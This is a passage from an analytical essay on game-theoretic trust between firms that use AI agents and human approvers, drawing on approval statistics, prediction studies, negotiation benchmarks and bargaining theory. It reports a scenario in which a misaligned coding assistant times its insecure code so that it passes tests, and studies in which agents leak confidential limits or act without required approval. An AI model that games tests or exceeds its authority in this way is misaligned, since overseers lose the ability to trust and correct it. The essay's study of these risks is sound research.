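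Finally, some form of partial trust must offer a better ratio of gain to loss than full trust. In the example, full trust risks 100 to gain 20, while partial trust risks 25 to gain 10. Lending half the money on the same terms would not work, because it would risk 50 to gain 10 and so become worthless at the same 83 per cent as the full loan. The owner could again lower the rate to that point.

### Approvers who can see the terms

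Partial trust works in this example only because the robot cannot tell it from full trust. If the robot could tell them apart, the owner would have it cooperate 83 per cent of the time under full trust and always defect under partial trust. Partial trust would then be worse than walking out, and the investor would again have no reason to simulate.

The 2024 paper proves in general that if the simulated player sees the simulator's move before acting, learning the odds never adds an equilibrium that is better for both players. The theorem assumes only that the simulated player never chooses a response when another would be better for both.

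This is a problem for approval at the last step, because a manager who reviews each deal normally sees its terms. If B sends a cheaper pallet as a precaution, A's manager will notice, and A could arrange for the manager to refuse such deals more often. B would need a precaution the manager cannot see, such as private insurance on the pallet.

### When the players must also coordinate

Learning the odds can also be worthwhile because the investor may need to know what the robot is planning, as well as how reliable it is. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, the investor and the owner must choose the same one of two projects. If they choose different projects, both get 0, while a player who opts out gets 1. If they choose the same project, the investor then decides whether to trust the robot. If she trusts it, each player gets 20 if the robot honours that trust; otherwise she gets -99 and the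 owner gets 40. If she withholds her trust, she gets 9 in the first project or 10 in the second, and the owner gets -99.

Without simulation, both opt out. With simulation, the owner still lowers his robot's rate of cooperation to the lowest the investor will accept, about 91 per cent in the first project and 92 per cent in the second. That leaves her with 9 or 10, no more than she would get by withholding trust. But this is much better than the 0 she would get by choosing the wrong project, so it is worth paying to find out which project the robot has chosen.

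If simulating the robot reduces the investor's payoff by 1, there is an equilibrium in which the owner submits a robot for the second project with probability 8/9 and a robot for the first project with probability 1/9. The investor almost always simulates. She gets 8.9 and the owner gets 21.7, compared with 1 each from opting out. The general theorem requires that the two players prefer different projects and that the owner loses enough when the investor withholds trust.

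There is probably no simple test for when learning the odds will help. The 2024 paper proves that deciding this is NP-hard for games in general, so no known method can do it quickly for every large game.

### Who sets the veto rate

All these results assume that the owner can set the odds. This is easy with a robot, because the owner can write the odds into its code. With a human approver, it depends on how much control the owner has over that person.

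A firm that chooses its approver has some control over the veto rate. If the investor will tolerate a rate of up to 17 per cent, and the candidates have rates of 3, 10 and 16 per cent, a selfish firm will appoint the candidate with the 16 per cent rate. A firm can also instruct its approver to refuse one request in six, or reward refusals until they reach the rate it wants.

Nobody has to plan this. A firm that promotes the managers who bring in the most money will tend to promote those who refuse as often as its partners will tolerate. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) makes the similar point that selection can produce AI systems whose behaviour looks strategic even if no one intended it.

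An independent approver, such as a regulator's inspector who neither gains from refusals nor answers to the firm, may still be hard to predict, but nobody sets their veto rate as high as the other side will tolerate. The investor then faces an ordinary decision under uncertainty. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Chari and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar decision, asking how to tell whether an AI system's imperfect alignment is good enough to justify delegating decisions to it.

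Learning the odds is useful in this case. Suppose the robot always recommends repaying the investor, but an independent approver must agree. Half of all approvers agree 97 per cent of the time and half only 70 per cent. If the investor trusts without knowing the approver's rate, she gains only 0.2 on average, because she gains 16.4 with the first kind and loses 16 with the second. If she pays 2 to learn the rate and walks out on the second kind, she gains 6.2 on average.

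Trust can also survive if the owner controls the robot but not the approver. Suppose the investor can pay 2 to predict the robot's recommendation exactly, and knows that the approver blocks 3 per cent of repayments. As in the original game, the owner submits a defecting robot 2 per cent of the time. The approver's unpredictability lowers the investor's payoff from 17.6 to 14.1 and raises the owner's from 20 to 22.4.

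This requires that the robot have no unpredictable randomness of its own. If it has some, the owner can program it to recommend repayment just 86 per cent of the time. After the approver's refusals, the final rate is again 83 per cent, and the investor has no reason to simulate.

Who sets the odds also affects what B can learn from a clean record. Kovařík and Petersen's team imagine a company that tests an AI coding assistant 1,000 times before using it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the assistant is misaligned. If a misaligned assistant would write insecure code 1 per cent of the time, passing every test reduces that chance to less than 1 in 20,000.

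But suppose a misaligned assistant chooses how often to write insecure code, cannot tell tests from real use, and gains only from insecure code in real use. Its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. It passes every test 37 per cent of the time, and when it does, it later writes insecure code about ten times on average. An assistant that passes is still 27 per cent likely to be misaligned. Similarly, 1,000 approvals without a refusal are strong evidence about an independent manager, but much weaker evidence if A can control how often the manager refuses.

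*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) distinguishes between using tests to screen out a misaligned system and using them to discipline a system's behaviour. Checking an independent approver's record only screens, because nobody adjusts the veto rate in response. If A controls the rate, the prospect of a check also disciplines A by giving it a reason to lower the rate, but only to the level B requires.

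Even if B cannot predict the manager's decisions, it can learn a good deal about A's control over the manager by asking who appoints, pays and can dismiss them. But B can put little trust in A's answers if A could be secretly paying the manager a bonus for refusing.

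## How predictable human approvers are

Although nobody can inspect a manager's reasoning, B only needs to predict whether the manager will sign. The largest record of people approving what AI systems propose comes from software development, where coding agents may ask for permission dozens of times a day.

### Approving by habit

For a long time, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) put the figure at 93 per cent.

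A veto rate of 3 per cent, as in the earlier examples, is therefore realistic for routine requests. If B simply releases its pallet, it gets 1.91 at a veto rate of 3 per cent and only slightly less, 1.79, at 7 per cent. The higher veto rate has a much larger effect on the grounded programs that simulate each other's approvers. With *e* = 0.1, their final rate of cooperation falls from 76 to 57 per cent.

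Both figures count only the requests that users saw. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files.

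A high approval rate does harm only if some requests are dangerous, so Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous one. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran.

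Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the commands, while an automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the comparison to explain why it was making the check the default, but the testers' failure rate is striking on its own.

The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tired. Still, they suggest that fatigue makes an approver easier to predict, since a forecast of approval would have been right about 83 per cent of the time early on and about 95 per cent later.

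This kind of predictability helps B but hurts A. A manager who approves everything hardly weakens the commitment, but also won't catch a wrong price or an illegal term.

### Plans and promises

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work, and users reject 39 per cent of these plans. For someone who knows only the overall rates, a user's answer to a plan has 0.96 bits of uncertainty, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss, while the answer to a routine request has only 0.19 bits.

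Approving a plan is closer to approving a commitment, because the user agrees to a whole course of action rather than just its next step. If A's manager signed only 61 per cent of releases, B would still gain 0.83 on average by releasing its pallet. But two grounded programs whose approvers both signed at that rate would cooperate only 14 per cent of the time with *e* = 0.1.

The 39 per cent may overstate how often people would refuse a finished deal. Someone who rejects a plan has lost little and can ask for a better one, so the rejection resembles vetoing a whole deal while negotiation is still under way. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that permission systems distinguish between refusing a single action and ruling out an entire approach. A rejection rate alone does not make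 that distinction.

Some users do take more care over actions that affect other people. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who lets the automated check approve all his coding work, but who reads each review the agent writes of another team's code before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health set the tool not to approve messages to other people. These are anecdotes from customers Anthropic chose to feature, but they are a reason not to apply the 97 per cent figure to promises made to another firm.

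A larger reason is that these users, unlike A's manager, had no counterpart relying on them and nothing to gain by refusing a harmless command.

People agree much less often when they can gain by refusing to cooperate. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, cite experiments in which people played the game repeatedly with changing partners and cooperated 28.5 per cent of the time. If A's manager signed that rarely, B would lose 0.15 on average by releasing its pallet. The comparison is loose because the players were choosing for themselves, not approving a program's recommendation.

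Several of the small language models that Gao and Raffo tested cooperated more than 80 per cent of the time in the same setting. If B asked one of these models what it would do in the manager's place, B could expect a profit of at least 1.4 from a deal that would lose money.

### Who is on duty, and under what rules

The same person may also decide differently on different days. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' decisions depended on the risk and scope of the action, whether it fitted the task, and how well they knew the agent. How closely they checked the action depended on trust, time pressure and the importance of the task. The researchers warn against treating repeated approvals as evidence of stable preferences, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue.

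A change of manager could matter more. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers how much autonomy they gave their coding agents in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6 per cent of the variation in their answers and differences between activities for only 2.1 per cent, while the remaining 70 per cent or so came from neither. The study measured ratings of autonomy, not actual approvals, but the results suggest that B would learn more from knowing who is on duty than what kind of request it is.

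B would learn little from a developer's reputation for being careful. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among the others, 67 per cent did, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way, at 70 per cent compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and Wermke's team allowed for how much the developers used agents.

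If A used a committee, the voting rule could matter as much as the members. The table shows how often a committee of three would approve if its members decided independently.

| Each member approves | Majority needed | All three needed |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99.7% | 91% |
| 61% | 66% | 23% |

A majority rule makes a likely approval more likely, while a unanimity rule gives every member a veto. In the bottom right cell, the committee approves less than a third of the time, so B should keep its pallet. Real members discuss the case and hear the same arguments, which would bring both columns closer to the rate for a single member.

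Written rules can make approval completely predictable by removing the person from the decision. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking them. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything in practice. A rule like this is code, so B's agent could read it along with the rest of A's program.

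Rules that people write can still differ from what they want. Salerno and colleagues describe a test by another researcher, Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The test compared approving each action, leaving the review to an automated model, and writing a policy in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less of the agent's overreach than either alternative. Even so, a person had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions at the time.

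### Predicting one person

B could also try to predict how A's particular manager would respond. One method is to build a "digital twin", a language model that is given a lot of information about a specific person and is meant to answer as they would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave each twin its human counterpart's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, abilities and preferences. They then asked the twins and the people new questions in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes.

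The twins scored 0.748, on a measure where 1 is a perfect match and an answer that is off by a quarter of the scale scores 0.75. A model that knew only basic facts such as age, sex and education scored 0.746. One that knew nothing about the person scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers added almost nothing to the match, but they helped somewhat in telling people apart. The average correlation with people was 0.20 for the twins and 0.15 for the model that knew only basic facts.

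Seeing how a person has behaved in the same task is more useful. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a language model trained on more than 10 million choices from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from their earlier ones. For people outside its training data, it typically gave a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice they made, compared with about 57 per cent for specialised psychological models.

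Predicting the next choice from a real record is easier than simulating a person from scratch. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) had Centaur play tasks by itself, including some it had trained on. In some runs it never adapted after the better option changed, and on another task it made many more errors than people do. Binz and colleagues had found its simulations humanlike on three other measures. A program that simulates A's manager at every level would need to simulate a person from scratch, which is less reliable than predicting the next choice from a record.

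The study closest to B's problem is *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* by Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025). They asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share with various online tools. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier ones and from those of similar people, and was right 85 per cent of the time. The test included only cases where people had chosen "always share" or "never share", which probably made the task easier.

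This is well above the two-thirds accuracy that the pallet swap requires, but overall accuracy can mislead. People allowed 69 per cent of the requests in the test, so someone who always guessed "allow" would also have been right more than two thirds of the time. In Claude Code, the same guess would be right 97 per cent of the time. Always guessing "allow" would be useless to B, because B would then release its pallet to every manager, and A would do best with a manager who refuses.

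As with any signal about the manager, B must release its pallet at least 33 percentage points more often to managers who will sign than to those who will refuse. The table applies this test to results from Wu and Yang's team.

| Forecast | Accuracy | Predicts "allow" when the person allows | Predicts "allow" when the person refuses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "allow" | 69% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
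| No past decisions | 67% | 66% | 31% | 35 points |
| Decisions from 1–4 tasks | 78% | 79% | 25% | 54 points |
| Decisions from 4–16 tasks | 85% | 85% | 15% | 70 points |

Without any past decisions, the model was right less often than the constant guess, but it just met B's requirement of 33 points. With a few past decisions, it was well above the requirement. Even a short record of A's approvals therefore puts a counterpart in a much better position to predict new ones.

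The averages hide large differences between people. The model predicted every decision correctly for 13 per cent of people, but only 49 per cent of decisions for one person. That person usually shared data for travel, health and smart-home tasks but not for social, financial or shopping tasks, so decisions about one group of tasks were a poor guide to decisions about the other.

### Predicting strategic choices

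*BehaviorBench*, a set of tests by Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), includes predicting people's choices in a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma played on an online teaching and research platform. When language models could see a player's earlier rounds, the best of them, Claude Opus 5, predicted the next choice correctly 77 per cent of the time. When they could see only the player's choices in other games, such as dividing money with a stranger, the models were right 43 to 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

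So B needs a record of similar decisions by A's manager. Hundreds of approved orders for office supplies would not help B much to predict whether the manager will honour a swap once B's pallet has left.

Even 77 per cent accuracy would be too low for cooperation to pay in the game those people played. Cooperating cost a player $300 and gave the other player $400, so it would pay only if it made the other player at least 75 percentage points more likely to cooperate. If both kinds of error are equally common, that requires 87.5 per cent accuracy, compared with two thirds for the pallet swap.

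Huang and colleagues also found that general-purpose models underestimate how much people differ. Across nine tasks, the leading models' predictions varied only 53 to 70 per cent as much as people's answers. Such a model may predict the average manager well but fail to predict an unusual one who always refuses.

### An approver with a reason to surprise

None of these people gained by proving a forecast wrong. The players in *BehaviorBench* made their choices between 2015 and 2023, before the models that predicted them came out. The participants in the permission study even had a reason to be predictable, because they were told they were training an assistant to follow their wishes.

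A manager with a whole-deal veto has no reason to surprise B, but B hardly needs a forecast in that case. Under a one-sided veto, a manager who plans to refuse gains from looking like one who will sign. B needs to know how often its forecast detects such a manager, and the forecast's accuracy on people with no reason to hide their intentions does not measure this.

Suppose B's forecast has the error rates in the last row of the table. A then gets 3 × 0.85 − 1 = 1.55 with a manager who signs and 3 × 0.15 = 0.45 with one who refuses, so it prefers the manager who signs. Now suppose that, 60 per cent of the time, a manager who plans to refuse can pass for one who plans to sign. A then gets 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 with the manager who refuses, so it prefers that one. The same is true whenever the disguise works more than about 52 per cent of the time, even if the forecast remains just as accurate for everyone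 else.

A could also make its manager's decisions unlike those of ordinary people. Binz and colleagues tested the model Centaur on four economic games, where it predicted 64 per cent of people's responses but only 35 per cent of those of an artificial agent whose choices had matching overall statistics. A manager who refuses on a secret schedule that A supplies might be similarly hard for such a model to predict.

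The simplest disguise is to behave well until the stakes are high. Suppose A's manager signs 99 ordinary swaps and then refuses one 300 times as large. A forecast of "will sign" is right 99 per cent of the time. B gains 2 from each ordinary swap, or 198 in all, but loses 300 on the last.

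## Whether an unreadable approver protects against exploitation

A manager who hides a plan to refuse is preparing to exploit B. But a manager may also keep plans secret for an innocent reason, to stop B from finding out how bad a deal A would accept.

The case for secrecy is strongest if B can run A's program. B can then test offers on a copy and send the real program the worst offer that the copy accepted. Each test can halve the range in which A's limit might lie, so 20 tests narrow it to about a millionth of the original range, and A sees none of them. B cannot copy A's manager, so it has to put offers to the manager one at a time, and a manager who notices what B is doing can start refusing offers they would otherwise have accepted.

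### What a hidden limit is worth

Suppose B has a machine it has no use for, and A wants to buy it. A's limit, the most it would pay, is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. B names one price, which A can accept or reject.

If A's program contains the limit, B reads it and asks for exactly that amount. A buys the machine but gains nothing, because the price equals what the machine is worth to A. B gets 1/2 on average.

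If only A's manager knows the limit, B has to guess. At a price *p*, the manager buys if the limit is at least *p*, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. B's expected income is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*),

which is highest at a price of 1/2, where B gets 1/4. A manager with a limit of 0.8 now pays 0.5 and keeps 0.3 for A. Half of all limits are above the price, by 1/4 on average, so A's expected gain is 1/8. The other half are below the price, and then no sale takes place, although the machine would have been worth 1/4 to A on average. These missed deals waste another 1/8.

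So secrecy does protect A, which gains 1/8 instead of nothing. But it costs B 1/4, and only half of that goes to A.

The benefit depends on B making the offer. If A makes the offer and knows that B has no other use for the machine, A can offer next to nothing, and its own limit doesn't matter. A could also hide its limit without a person, by keeping the number in an encrypted file that its program reads but B cannot open.

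### The price of one sentence

An agent that knows the limit may also reveal it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, measured how often this happens and what it costs, using a test called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. In each scenario, an AI agent negotiates for a simulated person over something like a refund, a hospital bill or a private sale.

The person sets two thresholds. The agent may accept any offer above the first without asking. It must ask before accepting an offer between the two, and it must never go below the second, which is the person's limit. The agent also needs the person's consent to share some documents. In 30 per cent of situations the person tightens the limit partway through, and in 10 per cent of scenarios no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away.

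The other side follows a fixed script. It opens with a poor offer and improves it by a set fraction of the remaining gap each time the agent rejects it or makes a counter-offer. Evidence such as a receipt can make it go further. But if the agent reveals the person's limit, the other side offers exactly that and stays there. Liu wrote 252 situations and combined each with seven behaviors for the other side, such as setting false deadlines or hiding instructions in its messages, for a total of 1,764 scenarios.

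Liu scored the deals on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the person's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could achieve. A careful agent that followed simple rules averaged 0.70. When Liu added one sentence stating the person's limit to the agent's messages and left its strategy unchanged, its average fell to 0.00.

Liu also tested 17 language models. An episode counted as a faithful success if the agent reached the right outcome without breaking the limit, exceeding its authority or revealing anything confidential. The rule-based agent did this in 92 per cent of episodes.

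| Share of episodes | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful success | 6% | 75% |
| Revealed the limit | 2% | 80% |
| Accepted a deal worse than the limit | 1% | 26% |
| Acted without a required approval | 2% | 23% |

Almost all the models revealed the limit more often than they broke it, and even the best one revealed it occasionally. In one episode, a broadband company had offered its customer a credit of $140. The customer's agent asked for $165, but added that the customer would file a complaint unless they agreed on at least $145. The company paid $145. Of the deals the models reached, 48 per cent involved at least one breach of duty.

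These figures come from openly available models, and stronger systems may leak less. The script is also harsher than many real opponents. Liu points out that language models often fail to exploit a limit they know, as *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) reported. Similarly, *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found that agents worked out early and accurately what the other side valued, but did not reliably get better deals as a result. The opening offers largely determined the final terms. Hiding the limit therefore protects A less from today's typical negotiating agents than the calculation suggests, because many of them would not have fully exploited it. That could change quickly as the agents improve.

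One argument for leaving the limit with the manager is that an agent can't reveal a limit it doesn't know. A's agent would then have to take each offer to the manager, but the agents in Liu's test did not always ask when they should have. For one model, Liu added a check in ordinary code that blocked binding steps without approval. The check stopped nearly all the unauthorised deals, but the model still revealed limits because the check did not inspect its messages.

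### Secrets that others try to learn

B may work out the limit even if nobody reveals it. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), another negotiation test, instructs agents to infer the other side's hidden limit from its language and price changes. A firm that has raised its offer in smaller and smaller steps is probably close to the most it will pay.

Hiding a rule can also hurt the side that hides it. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a bank that keeps its loan approval rule secret. Applicants guess the rule from other people's results and adjust their applications to fit.

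Suppose the bank approves scores of 600 or more, and many applicants could raise their scores to 600 with some effort. If they believe 595 is enough, they stop there, and the bank refuses them all. Few applicants may have started with scores between 595 and 600, but many more move into that range because of the mistaken guess. The bank then loses customers who would have repaid, and it cannot easily foresee this because it does not know what applicants believe about its rule. Ghalme and colleagues call the increase in the bank's errors the price of opacity. It can be large, although in some cases secrecy reduces errors.

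A's manager could lose good deals in the same way. B might be willing to meet the manager's standard but misjudge it and make an offer that falls slightly short. The firms then lose the deal if B can make only one offer, or just time if B can try again.

That delay can reduce the gains from a deal. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which an AI buyer knew the likely demand for a product and an AI seller did not. The agents nearly always reached a deal, but took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal bargaining under the same secrecy. The delay used up 21 to 34 per cent of the possible gains, depending on how heavily the researchers penalised waiting.

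The same experiment suggests that some protection does not depend on secrecy. The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with at most 0.6 per cent for the stronger groups. Liang and Xu had deliberately left out human sign-off. A manager who checked the figures, or a few lines of code that did the same, could have stopped those contracts even if B had known exactly what would be checked.

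### When a secret makes the deal possible

In some deals, both sides are better off if one of them can keep a secret. Kovařík and colleagues showed this by extending their example of an investor and a robot's owner. After a successful deal, the owner has to put his profits into a password-protected account. The investor can try to guess the password, and she takes the money if she succeeds.

If the investor can predict the robot's exact actions, she can also predict the password it will choose. The owner foresees that he will lose his profits, so he refuses to deal. The investor loses too, because she would have gained from an honest deal but cannot credibly promise not to look.

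If she can learn only the odds, a random password is safe. Knowing that the robot picks each combination of six letters with equal probability still leaves her with about 309 million possibilities. She can also learn how likely the robot is to cooperate, which is enough for both sides to gain in the version of the game with partial trust. Kovařík and colleagues used this construction to prove that learning only the odds can sometimes support cooperation that fails under exact prediction.

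The example supports opacity, but only about the password. The investor needs to know how the robot will treat her money, and she has no honest use for the password. A random number generator would also hide a password better than a human approver, since people tend to choose passwords that others can guess.

Kovařík and colleagues note that the owner's interest in being readable depends on whom he faces. He might obscure his robot's design against an outright opponent. If he wants the investor's trust, he might make the design easier to understand, or even pay part of the cost of studying it.

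### Threats

So far, A could always walk away and be no worse off than before. Threats remove that option. Suppose B demands 10 from A and threatens that, if A refuses, it will do something that leaves A worse off by 20. B would also lose 5 by carrying out the threat.

Once A has refused, B has no reason to carry out its threat. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, describes this as a built-in weakness of threats, because carrying them out leaves the threatener worse off and so the victim may not believe them. B can make its threat believable by submitting a program that always punishes a refusal and letting A read it. "I will punish you unless you pay" is a conditional commitment, just like "I will cooperate if you do."

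The ability to make such commitments therefore supports both cooperation and extortion. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of criminals who lock a victim's data and demand a ransom. They are more likely to be paid if they can commit to restoring the data afterwards. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns of an "arms race" in which assistants that are better at committing get their way at other people's expense, although the same ability would let them make agreements that each side can verify.

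Assume that B's program is binding and that A will give in with probability *q*. B gets 10 if A gives in and loses 5 if it doesn't, so the threat is worth

10*q* − 5(1 − *q*) = 15*q* − 5

to B. The threat pays if *q* is more than 1/3. In general, if *g* is what B gains from compliance and *c* is what it costs to carry out the threat, *q* must be more than

*c* / (*g* + *c*).

Nothing in this formula depends on whether B is certain about A's manager. If B knows that the manager will decide by tossing a coin, the threat is worth 2.5. It is also worth 2.5 if B knows nothing about the manager except that half of all managers give in. An unreadable manager deters B only by making it less likely, on average, that the threat will work. (A B that disliked risk would need somewhat better odds.)

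Opacity can help a manager who would give in, as long as enough others would not. The table compares two groups of managers.

| Share who would give in | B's expected gain from threatening an unreadable manager | Whom B threatens if managers are unreadable | Whom B threatens if managers are readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | −1.25 | Nobody | The 25% who would give in |
| 50% | 2.5 | Everybody | The 50% who would give in |

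In the first group, the managers who would give in are safe because B cannot tell them apart from the rest. In the second, secrecy protects nobody and harms the managers who would refuse. B would leave them alone if it could read them, but because it can't, it threatens them and then carries out the threat, which costs their firm 20.

A readable refusal is therefore the better protection. If A's program never recommends paying under threat, and the manager can only accept or reject its recommendations, then *q* is 0 regardless of the manager. The threat would cost B 5 and bring in nothing. This protection fails if the manager can also pay another way, such as by bank transfer, because B could then threaten the manager directly.

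Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) gives everyday examples of visible refusals. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver cannot turn off the alarm and lock. Time locks on bank vaults work the same way, since threatening the staff is useless if they cannot open the vault. These devices work only if the other side learns about them before making the threat. If B has already committed itself irrevocably, A's refusal leads to the outcome both wanted to avoid.

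A program that refuses threats must also distinguish them from hard bargaining. According to *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the two have the same payoff structure, since in both the parties negotiate over a payment that leaves them better off than the worst outcome. The programs could compare the proposed punishment with what would have happened if B had never approached A. In the machine sale, a refusal leaves A where it started, while here it leaves A 20 worse off. But the comparison will not always be that simple, because B may have a legitimate reason to withdraw from a deal or take A to court.

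An approver at B would weaken B's threat for the same reason that A's manager weakens the pallet swap. After A has refused, a manager who cares only about B's payoff will block the punishment to save B 5. If A expects punishment with probability *a*, it loses 20*a* on average by refusing, so paying 10 makes sense only if *a* is above 1/2. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that commitments may be believable only if no human can intervene. People who want to make threats, like people who want to make trustworthy promises, may therefore prefer to remove human approvers.

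### A limit that everyone can see

Negotiators often gain from needing someone else's approval because the other side knows that the approver is hard to please. This gain therefore doesn't show that unreadable approvers are useful.

Schelling wrote that "in bargaining, weakness is often strength". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who is a company's agent. The company's board has authorised the agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, the seller may as well accept $16,000, because the agent cannot pay more.

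The machine sale shows how much such a constraint can be worth. Suppose A's board caps the price at 0.1, and B knows that nobody can change the cap. If the manager's limit is hidden, B asks for 0.1, because it would ask for more if the cap allowed. The table gives each side's average gain.

| | A's gain | B's gain | Lost in missed deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Limit readable, no cap** | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
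| **Limit hidden, no cap** | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| **Limit hidden, known cap of 0.1** | 0.405 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| **Limit readable, known cap of 0.1** | 0.405 | 0.095 | 0 |

With the cap in place, A gains more than three times as much as it does from secrecy alone. Hiding the limit as well gains A nothing more, and it prevents a few sales in which the machine is worth less than 0.1 to A. B would have lowered its price in those cases if it had known the limit.

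The cap works only if B believes it. If B thinks it is a bluff, B will still ask for 0.5. A cannot agree to that, so neither side gets anything, and both would have done better without the cap. Schelling warned that a constraint is a "needless surrender of flexibility" unless the other side can see and understand it. He also noted that the other side may try to get around it by negotiating with whoever has the power to lift it. For example, if B can contact the members of A's board, B might persuade them to meet early and lift the cap.

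B can use the same tactic. Schelling imagined a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer who says "$16,000, cross my heart" wins, unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". If they bargain by letter, each may commit before the other's letter arrives, and then they cannot make a deal. Programs that read each other before acting could check for an existing commitment, but this would reward whoever committed first.

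### Ratification as bargaining strength

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) applied Schelling's idea to international agreements that need approval at home. Putnam called the agreements that would win approval a country's win-set. A small win-set helps a negotiator refuse concessions. During the Panama Canal treaty negotiations, the US Secretary of State repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. But if both countries' win-sets are small, they may not overlap, and then no agreement is possible.

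Haller and Holden's *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (1997) found the same trade-off in a formal model. A group that requires more than a simple majority to ratify a deal can get a larger share of the gains, but a minority may then block a deal that would have benefited the group. Sethi and Yoo's *Group bargaining*, which used a later model, also found that a group's share rises with the majority it requires.

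Being unpredictable has the opposite effect in Putnam's account. If the other side doubts that a deal will win approval, the deal is worth less to it, so it asks for more. It may even pretend to have doubts in order to get a better offer. Doubts about A's manager would affect the pallet swap in the same way. Under a one-sided veto, B expects 2 if the manager always signs but only 1.4 if the manager refuses 20 per cent of the time, so B would need an extra 0.6 to be equally well off.

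Putnam concluded that a negotiator should try to convince the other side that the proposed deal is certain to win approval but that a slightly worse one is not. Before a 1978 summit in Bonn, President Jimmy Carter tried to do this with the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, over American controls on oil prices. Carter sent a senator to Bonn and then spoke privately with Schmidt about his own political problems. Schmidt came away believing that Congress would not accept an immediate end to the controls, but that Carter could end them by 1981.

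An ideal approver for bargaining is therefore highly predictable. B should be sure that A's manager will sign at a price of 0.1 and refuse at 0.11. An unreadable manager might refuse 0.1 or accept 0.11, so B has less reason to trust the deal and may be more tempted to try a price above 0.1.

Evidence that ratification helps negotiators in practice is weaker than the theory might suggest. Hug and Koenig (2002) observe that a well-known collection of case studies found hardly any general support for the simple version of Putnam's hypothesis. This may be because a small win-set can exclude good deals as well as bad ones. Koenig and Slapin (2004) describe a model in which a tough legislature helps its government unless the two become too divided, in which case the result reflects what the legislature wants instead.

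In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys found more support for the idea by dropping the assumption that approvers only compare each deal with having none. In his model, rejecting a deal leads to more negotiation, so an approver may turn down an acceptable offer in the hope of a better one. The other side anticipates this and improves its offer, which benefits the negotiator even if the approver would prefer any deal to none. The exceptions are extreme cases where negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide.

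These results apply most directly to a manager who can veto the whole deal, as a parliament can with a treaty. If the manager can veto only one side of it, a reputation for being hard to please only gives B a reason to keep its pallet.

### Readable programs that nobody can exploit

Whether an unreadable approver protects against exploitation also depends on what the readable program does. In the pallet swap, B could exploit A's agent only because that agent would accept any arrangement worth more than 0.

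The identical-code program and FairBot are just as readable, but both would reject such an unequal deal, and B can see this in advance. They can miss some acceptable deals as a result, but a hidden limit has the same drawback.

An unreadable approver is still useful when A cannot bind itself to such a rule. A firm may want to be able to accept a poor deal in an emergency, such as when it urgently needs a part. If its program contains that exception, B can find and exploit it. Leaving the exception to a manager's judgement hides it from B, although B may then try to convince the manager that there is an emergency.

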